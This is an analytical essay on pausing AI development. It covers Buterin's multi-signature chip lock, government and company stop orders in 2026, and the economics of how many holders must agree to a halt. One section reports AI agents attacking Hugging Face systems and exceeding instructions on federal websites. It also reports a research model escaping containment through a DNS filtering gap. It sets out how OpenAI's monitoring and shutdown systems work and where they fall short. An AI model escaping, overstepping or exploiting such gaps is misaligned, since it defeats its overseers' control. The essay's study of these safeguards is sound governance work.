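Many critics fear the people who would control AI chips more than the chips themselves. They argue that whoever ran a worldwide system of compute control would have enormous power and could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, especially while many democracies are weakening. They also consider uranium controls a poor precedent, because inspectors can watch a nuclear plant without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many kinds of people, and nobody has found a way to single out the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest.

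Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argue that governments would need much more intrusive controls if they waited until dangerous AI was already in use, and that even those might fail. This is a fair point about timing, but they assume that governments would later give up the milder powers, or at least not add to them.

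The privacy objection has little force against the weekly signature, which requires no inspection of anyone's work. The objection about power is stronger. None of the three bodies could use its signature to run an AI system or single out an opponent, but each could make demands by threatening to stop most of the world's AI. Requiring one signatory to have no military ties does not prevent this. It gives a civilian body a veto over reckless development, but the other two could still halt everyone's chips for a military reason, such as blinding an enemy whose forces depended on AI more than their own side's did.

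Buterin fears that a few people will control advanced AI if there is no shared way to pause it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacked Plan C, a strategy that the writer Scott Alexander wanted to keep open. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would race into the lead, pause together when AI became really dangerous, and release a safe system just before their rivals caught up. Buterin thought this differed only in tone from openly trying to dominate everyone else. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarised his argument that if several laboratories tried it, each might see the others as the danger.

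Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, similarly argued that a company should not decide when its own work must stop, and that the decision needs a legitimate authority "outside the race". Such an authority is hard to find because international bodies get their money and instructions from governments, and the governments with the most influence over them are often the ones racing.

Buterin has more recently suggested other ways to spread power, including publicly available models, stronger defences and, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), splitting up model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Public models are hard to reconcile with a pause, because people who had already downloaded one could keep running it on any hardware without a lock. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on public release essential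 to most plans for a halt. Buterin could answer that the soft pause is meant to deny compute to a runaway superintelligence, not to stop models that run on a few ordinary machines.

A last group of critics doubts that the pause would ever happen. One told Buterin that the idea was "naive" without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never come. Buterin replied, as quoted by Coinlive, that the task was daunting but so was almost every other proposal for dealing with strong AI. The lock reduces the need for force because the chips stop by themselves, but it does not help with a government that makes its own chips without the lock. Other governments would have to persuade that government, threaten it or cut off its supplies of chipmaking equipment, and succeed years before anyone needed the pause.

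## Stop orders against AI work by a government and by companies

Governments and companies can halt AI work even though AI chips do not yet have locks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI paused training of its strongest models for eleven days that September, and in November Anthropic postponed its next large training run. In each case a single government or company made the decision, and most of the world's AI chips kept running as before.

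| Halt | Who ordered it | What kept running | Time to take effect | Who bore the cost | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July | Commerce Department | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' | About a day | Anthropic and its customers | The government |
| OpenAI's training pause, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Its public services and its rivals' training | Nearly three hours for the run that prompted it | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI |
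| Delay to Anthropic's next model, November to January | Anthropic | Its other research and existing models | At once, as the run had not begun | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic |

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) traces the directive's legal authority to export controls, which let the government forbid companies to supply sensitive technology to foreigners without a licence. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, describes the directive as "unprecedented".

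Export rules can affect customers inside the United States as well as abroad, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. An online service also has no quick way to check its users' citizenship. Together, these probably explain why a ban on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. By the next day, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) was already calling the withdrawal a recall.

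The motive was most likely cybersecurity. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and saw it as a preview of how the government would apply an executive order issued that month on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Yet some cybersecurity executives and experts were among the first to object. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that by Monday a group of them had asked the administration to lift the directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries.

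Mythos and Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. During the halt, Anthropic could use the same chips to run its other models, so it lost much less than it would have if a site-wide licence had expired. But it could not end the halt itself, so once the order was in force, the Commerce Department had much the same power over the two models as a Japanese governor had over an idle reactor.

The government's intervention was less disruptive for OpenAI because it came before the model was on sale. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Other customers had to wait but had not built anything on GPT-5.6, whereas users of Mythos and Fable lost tools they already had. Stratfor warned that such restrictions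 could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, whose models the directive did not cover.

The June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is fair if developers expect another directive if they refuse. A government that has shown it can pull a model from sale has strong leverage when it asks to inspect the next one, so its authority to halt gives it something close to authority to enable.

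Conner notes that it remains unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it, among other things, so outsiders cannot tell which model might prompt another such order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the government to be able to block the training and release of dangerous models, but through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. A published process would still help, because a company could see what it had to do to have a stop order lifted.

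### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already paused some training before September. In July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and test its security, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

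The company also introduced a new rule, according to Fortune (2026). Monitoring software would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff had to pause the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A tired or undecided employee therefore could not keep a suspect run going by failing to reach a conclusion.

The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this on to customers. For work that runs all year, this equals 73 extra days of computing, about five times the length of the August pause. The monitoring that prepares a company to halt work may therefore cost it more than an occasional halt.

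On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the August rule applied, the run exceeded its limit by about two hours.

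OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a replacement from scratch. This was a real loss, though OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported on 11 September that the company was turning away new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones. A company with such a shortage can use at least some idle training chips to serve customers.

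OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, but the public learned of it only on the 25th. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The training may have stopped days before the announcement, or OpenAI may have dated the pause from the incident. A rival deciding whether to pause as well could not have independently checked which was true. The weekly signatures that Buterin proposed would be public, so anyone could at least see when one was missing.

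The company also decided for itself when to restart. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. It restarted training on 1 October.

### Thirty-five seconds

In November OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop a job, using a central system of the same name that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the system as one of several layers of protection, which also include isolated environments for research models and close monitoring of models that staff use.

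The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier approvals.

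This stop button works partly as a renewable permission. A job must keep requesting approval because each cached approval lasts a few seconds. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses every request until service returns. A fault in Control Room could therefore stop all of OpenAI's frontier research within about a minute, even if nobody intended to stop it.

That risk is easy to accept for research, because the company that chose the default also bears most of the consequences of a lapse, and its researchers can usually resume work the next day. OpenAI has not put its public services under the same system. It says those services have a more centralised design and their own shutdown procedures, but excluding them also protects more than a billion users from faults in Control Room.

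The 35 seconds cover only the time from the decision to the stop. In the September incident, a working Control Room could have ended the run within about 16 minutes if the first alert had triggered it automatically, and detection would have taken nearly all of that time. If the monitor had missed the escape, a faster switch would not have helped. Control Room also depends on jobs requesting permission from OpenAI's own software, so a model copied to somebody else's computers could run without it.

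While training was paused, OpenAI went further and proposed changing the default for whole training runs, so that a run would stop unless somebody made the case for continuing it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. The ideal would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear and aviation companies prepare, though OpenAI accepts that AI developers cannot yet match their rigour. However, as long as OpenAI judges its own case, it decides whether to permit the run and is also the party that would lose most by refusing.

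### Six weeks' delay, two or three days gained

Anthropic's halt in November was gentler because nothing was running yet. The company postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

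Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. At that rate, each week of delay would postpone those capabilities by about 8 to 12 hours.

Their estimate comes from a computer model that simulates how quickly AI systems take over AI research and then other work. The forecasters use it to project how much later AI would reach set levels of ability under a given policy. They are uncertain about much of what goes into the model, so it produces a wide range of possible delays, and they report the median. For the pretraining delay, they assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue. They think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

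The small result is plausible, because a halt has much less effect if the most important work can continue. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and find better training methods, so the postponed run should start from a better position than it would have in November.

The forecasters' estimates for a different measure support this explanation. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones.

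| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has a much larger estimated effect, because it applies to one model after another and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The comparison slightly favors the waiting periods, because the forecasters assumed that the 14-day wait would last throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

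These figures are all estimates, and the AI Futures Project has long argued for stronger action than Anthropic has taken. But its estimate is consistent with Amodei's claim that six weeks is a lot in a race, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead from a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

### The cost of halting alone

If a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* months and halts all its work, including research, for *D* months, the halt can delay dangerous AI by at most the smaller of *D* and *L*, because dangerous AI arrives as soon as any developer builds it. For example, a developer that leads by three months and halts for six delays dangerous AI by at most three months and ends up three months behind.

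Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if all the American companies halted together, they could gain only about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and concludes that it probably requires an agreement with China.

The calculation assumes that rivals won't change their behavior. Amodei hopes they will, because in his experience companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. The evidence on halts is mixed. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Three months later, Anthropic delayed its own training run for its own reasons. OpenAI had resumed training by then, so the two halts did not overlap, and each company could catch up while the other was waiting.

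Another reason to go first, according to Lifland, is to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly for this reason and partly to gain time. If talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. On this view, even a halt that gained little time could be worthwhile if it made an agreement more likely. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", largely because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

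A company can also have good reasons to halt that do not depend on its rivals. OpenAI needed to repair its containment whether or not anyone else stopped, and Anthropic needed better protection against theft. Investors do not always punish such decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its waiting period and training delay. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery, but the announcement did not alarm shareholders. They might react differently to a halt that cut off paying customers.

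Companies that want to stop together face further obstacles. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui noted that they might struggle to agree. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A government could remove that legal risk by ordering the pause itself. That month President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

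## How many holders should have to agree

OpenAI and Anthropic could each halt their own work without asking anyone, but bodies that share control of AI chips need a rule for how many of them must agree. Under any rule, the chips may stop when there is no danger or keep running when there is.

In the cases so far, people feared different mistakes. General Lemnitzer worried about a weapon that would not fire, while Kennedy's advisers worried about a launch nobody had ordered. Reactor designers and Japanese governors worried more about failing to stop in time, and the designers let any two of four sensor channels force a shutdown.

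### Everyone's approval or anyone's

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of approving projects when the people judging them sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one person's approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to committees of n members in which at least k must approve, where k can be any number from 1 to n.

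For AI chips, the project is another week of running. Suppose a warning arrives and three holders judge it independently. If the warning is false, each wrongly refuses to sign 5 percent of the time. If the danger is real, each recognises it and refuses 60 percent of the time. When q is the chance that one holder refuses, the chance of a halt is

3-of-3 rule: 1 − (1 − q)³

2-of-3 rule: 3q²(1 − q) + q³

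With q = 0.05, the 3-of-3 rule stops the chips needlessly in 14.3 percent of cases and the 2-of-3 rule in 0.7 percent. With q = 0.6, they stop the chips in 93.6 and 64.8 percent of real dangers. For other numbers of holders, the chance of a halt is the sum of

C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

over every j from n − k + 1 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n.

Which rule is better depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm each mistake does. In the earlier example of a nervous official, one warning in twenty is right, a halt does 1 unit of harm and the disaster would do 100. The expected loss per warning is then about 0.5 under the 3-of-3 rule and 1.8 under 2-of-3. The 3-of-3 rule is better as long as the disaster is at least ten times as bad as a halt. If only one warning in a thousand is right, the disaster has to be about 470 times as bad for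 that to hold.

Sah and Stiglitz also found, more generally, that the best number of approvals rises as bad projects become more common or cause larger losses. A simple majority is best only in special cases, such as when people are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and projects would break even on average without screening.

Holders who miss a danger also get another chance at the next weekly vote. If they judge the evidence afresh then, the 2-of-3 rule will have stopped the chips in 88 percent of real dangers by the second vote. This helps against a slow danger, such as a laboratory preparing a forbidden training run, but not against an AI system that does its damage in three days.

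### Signatures that fail to arrive

A signature can also go missing by accident. Suppose all three bodies want the chips to run, but each signature has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to arrive in any week. Under the 3-of-3 rule, all 156 signatures in a year must arrive, so the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.999^156, or 14.5 percent. A lapse under the 2-of-3 rule requires at least two signatures to fail in the same week, which has a chance of about three in a million, or 0.016 percent over a year.

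| Signatures needed to run | Halts on a false warning | Halts in real danger | Chance of a lapse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 64.8% | 0.016% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 93.6% | 14.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 68.3% | 0.00005% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 91.3% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.0% | 22.9% |

The 4-of-5 rule looks like the best compromise. It catches nearly as many real dangers as the 3-of-3 rule, with about a sixth of the needless halts and very few lapses. At the odds and losses assumed above, the two rules have the same expected loss per warning, before counting lapses. The 5-of-5 rule does better on warnings alone, but it would lapse in almost one year in four and gives each of the five bodies a veto.

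More holders would allow better compromises, but each needs experts who can judge a warning. Sah (1991) draws a rough analogy with a theorem from engineering, which shows that an infinite number of unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system. To an economist, an infinite number of parts means an infinite cost.

These figures assume failures are independent, but one blackout tripped nine American reactors, and a fault at one control centre in Wyoming cut off fifty missiles. Three signing bodies might use the same cloud company or publish to the same blockchain. Suppose each signature still fails 0.1 percent of the time, but one failure in ten hits all three bodies at once. The yearly chance of a lapse under 2-of-3 then rises from 0.016 to 0.53 percent. Under 3-of-3 it falls slightly, to 13.6 percent, because more of the failures coincide. Spare signatures protect against separate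 faults, so the bodies would gain more from using different networks and suppliers than from adding a sixth member that relies on the same ones.

Judgements can also fail together. If all three bodies rely on one laboratory's report, they will all be right or all be wrong, and every rule in the table will give the same 5 and 60 percent.

A *grace period* lets chips keep running for a while after a missed renewal. With one extra week, the chips stop only if the signatures are incomplete two weeks in a row. If failures in different weeks are unrelated, the extra week reduces the yearly chance of a lapse under the 3-of-3 rule from 14.5 percent to about 0.05 percent. It helps much less when a war or a lost key causes a long failure.

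Like a longer licence, a grace period means a longer wait before a deliberate refusal takes effect. Designers could shorten the wait by letting holders send a signed refusal that stops the chips at once, and keeping the grace period for when holders are silent. This would work only if the owner did not block the refusal. A grace period does nothing about holdouts, since everyone bargains towards the later date instead.

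### One holder who disagrees

Under the 3-of-3 rule, one mistaken holder is enough to stop every chip. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several people can each take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each has a chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action would do good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

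1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one example, a single person would mistakenly act about 16 percent of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person would do so about half the time. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person who acts is the one whose estimate is furthest off.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the same formula applies when any one person can spoil something that needs everyone. They give the example of a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays. If every holder must sign each week for the chips to run, a single holder can stop running chips by refusing to sign, and can keep them off in the same way.

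AI development without shared control has the opposite bias, because any developer can go ahead alone. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous training run to be safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Charbel Raphael wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was "defecting" by not announcing even a short, symbolic pause. Such a pause might have helped make pausing normal, but every other developer could still have decided for itself whether to pause.

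Bostrom and colleagues cite Security Council vetoes as examples of spoiling, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests. Russia's vetoes over Syria mostly seem to be of that kind. The eight mayors around the Genkai reactors are a better example of spoiling, because they probably disagreed in part over how great the danger was. Minuteman's designers guarded against spoiling by letting other crews override a lone objector.

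As a remedy, the holders could share their evidence before anyone acts. Each could also allow for the chance that it is the outlier, and act alone only on much stronger evidence than it would otherwise need. Or they could vote by majority and respect the result, an approach the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Three signing bodies could follow such a vote by promising that all will sign whenever two want to. While they kept the promise, the 3-of-3 lock would work like a 2-of-3 rule, with fewer needless halts but a much lower chance of stopping a real danger.

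The obvious objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that wrong. They admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses, but reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures. People probably have the opposite bias about halts, since they remember the needless ones.

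### Several permits for one car park

Many vetoes cause problems besides mistakes. In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) studied what happens when several people can each exclude others from a resource, which the legal scholar Michael Heller had named an *anticommons*. The resource gets too little use, the opposite of the overuse that occurs on a common pasture, where nobody can keep others out.

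Their example is a car park near a village. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both. Suppose 120 drivers would park there for free, and each dollar on the total price deters ten of them.

| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Sellers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | 40 | $320 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 | 30 | $270 |

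Drivers pay more and the sellers together earn less, because each seller gains from raising its own price but ignores the sales the others lose. With n sellers, the number of cars falls to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if parking were free, so with enough sellers the car park is nearly empty.

This objection is serious if three bodies must each license every chip or customer separately and can charge for approval or attach conditions. It applies less to Buterin's proposal, because a body that signs one message for all chips cannot raise the price for one hospital or developer. Such a body could still withhold its signature to bargain with governments, but the parties normally reach a deal and the chips keep running.

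The result also depends on drivers needing every permit. If any two of the three colours were enough, drivers could refuse to buy the most expensive one, and the sellers would have to undercut one another unless they colluded. A 2-of-3 or 4-of-5 rule would limit what chip licensors could charge in the same way.

Heller's example was Moscow in the 1990s, where kiosks crowded the streets while the shops behind them stood empty because a tenant needed permission from several agencies. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 reactor was similar in some ways, since it needed approval from both the regulator and the governor, but neither was selling permits. Buchanan and Yoon allow that officials may want something other than money or may have the right to refuse only for good reason, and that a zealot may turn down any compensation. They also accept that environmental agencies with a veto have prevented some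 harmful projects along with useful ones. An anticommons, where each of several holders can block use, is close to ideal for a nuclear warhead.

### Refusals that matter only when everyone else signs

The table above assumes that holders refuse whenever they see danger. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a reason to doubt that people do this under a unanimity rule. Their argument was about juries, but it also applies to chips if signing is treated as the equivalent of voting to convict.

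Suppose A examines a warning and concludes that the danger is real. Holders reach that conclusion twelve times as often when it is true as when it is false (60 percent of the time against 5 percent), so A's estimate of the probability of danger rises from 5 percent to 39 percent. But A's refusal changes the outcome only if B and C both sign, which they would do in 16 percent of real dangers and 90 percent of false alarms. A should therefore estimate the probability of danger on the assumption that B and C have seen nothing wrong, which lowers it to 10 percent.

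When a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as a halt, a 10 percent risk is still enough reason to refuse. But if six holders must all sign, the same calculation lowers A's estimate to 0.8 percent, which is too low to justify a halt, so A should sign despite its own evidence. The others can reason the same way, so each may approve something that worries it because it trusts the rest to have checked. The full model accounts for this, which makes each signature less informative but does not remove the effect. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring a jury to be unanimous could lead it to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than majority rule would. Requiring unanimity for chips could likewise lead to more missed dangers and more needless halts.

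Under a 2-of-3 rule, A's refusal decides the outcome only when one of the others has also refused. That second refusal raises A's confidence to 76 percent, so A has no reason to ignore its own evidence.

The cases show little sign of holders doubting themselves in this way. In 2023, for example, Russia vetoed aid to Syria despite thirteen votes in favour. But the model assumes that holders want the same thing and differ only in what they know, and Russia wanted something else. Three technical bodies with the same task would fit the model better, especially if they signed publicly one at a time, so that the last could see what the others had done.

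*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) gave two replies, the first being that real juries can fail to reach a verdict. Povilonis (2026) notes that 49 American states require a unanimous jury in serious criminal cases both to convict and to acquit, and any other result is a hung jury. A juror therefore has to consider that their vote also matters when all the others want to acquit, not only when all the others see guilt.

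The second reply is that jurors talk before they vote. In an informal poll, A can tell B and C what it has seen, so nobody has to guess. Coughlan found that with either change, there are general conditions under which jurors do best by voting on their honest impression of the evidence, and that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) showed in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that discussion helps less when the holders differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose A, B and C must all sign to keep the chips running. B and C will sign only if none of the three has found a problem, while A will refuse only if all three have. If A finds a problem and reports it, the chips stop. If A keeps quiet, B and C may sign, and A risks nothing because it can still refuse after hearing what they found. Unanimity therefore gives the holder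 most eager to keep the chips running a reason to hide a problem it has found.

Hiding evidence is riskier for A under majority rule than under unanimity. If A does not know how cautious the others are, its silence might persuade two bolder holders to run the chips when A would want them stopped. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that this risk can be enough to make honesty the better choice under majority rule, but it is never enough under unanimity unless everyone is known to want the same outcome given the same evidence.

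*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) shows that when members can talk before they vote, publicly or privately and for as many rounds as they like, every rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. The members can agree on a decision while they talk and then all vote for it, and no single member can change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity one member can, so fewer outcomes are possible. If five bodies meet before they sign, the choice between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 may therefore matter less for their judgement than for how well the arrangement withstands lapses, stolen keys and holdouts.

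### Separate rules for stopping and restarting

An ordinary signature rule uses the same threshold for every decision. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two holders can start a halt by refusing to sign, and the same two can continue it indefinitely. But a holder facing a sudden warning knows much less than one who has studied it for two weeks, and there is no reason the same threshold should suit both starting a halt and continuing it.

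| Rule with five holders | Refusals that start a halt | Refusals that keep it going | Who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five must sign, always | 1 | 1 | Any one, indefinitely |
| Four must sign, always | 2 | 2 | Any two, indefinitely |
| Four to run, but three can restart after two weeks | 2 | 2 at first, then 3 | Any two, for two weeks |
| Three to run, but four to restart | 3 | 2 | Any two, once the chips are off |

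The third arrangement makes a halt fairly easy to start and harder to prolong. Its value depends on what the holders learn during the two weeks. If they learn nothing, each still has a 60 percent chance of recognising a real danger, and three or more will want to continue the halt in only 68 percent of real dangers. If an investigation raises each holder's chance to 90 percent, three or more will want to continue it in 99 percent.

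It also weakens holdouts. Suppose that during a halt everyone else loses 1 unit a week and the holdouts lose nothing. Under the bargaining formula used for the Security Council, two bodies that could keep the chips off for a year could expect a concession worth 26 units, compared with 1 unit if they could keep them off for only a fortnight. The restart would have to come with a licence lasting perhaps three months. Otherwise the same two bodies could refuse again the following Monday and keep the chips off for most of the year.

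A halted chip should need signatures to restart, even if it needs fewer than before. If chips instead restarted by themselves after two weeks unless a majority voted to extend the halt, bargaining power would move to whoever's vote was needed for the extension, because the chips would run by default. A dishonest owner could also get around the halt by blocking the message that extended it.

The last arrangement in the table suits people who are more afraid of restarting too soon. It would be very disruptive for a site-wide licence, because two bodies could keep hospitals and banks waiting after the other three were ready to restart. It is easier to accept for a halt that spares existing uses of AI, like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

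Scientists once halted their own work and restarted it by agreement. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. The moratorium had a planned occasion for ending it, which Buterin's proposal lacks. The scientists also belonged to one profession, mostly wanted to get back to work, and could not switch off one another's laboratories.

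Chips could require more holders to agree to some actions than to others without much added complexity. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor that counts valid signatures from different signers and can require more of them for some kinds of update than for others. An update could also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, so the holders also need a rule for approving such changes.

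That rule can safely be strict. If all five must approve a change and one refuses, the old rules stay in force and the chips keep running, so a holdout gains little by refusing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such lasting rules could assure a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI of a continuing say over how others use the technology. Without that assurance, the country might feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. However, the same strictness would make a mistake in the original rules hard to correct.
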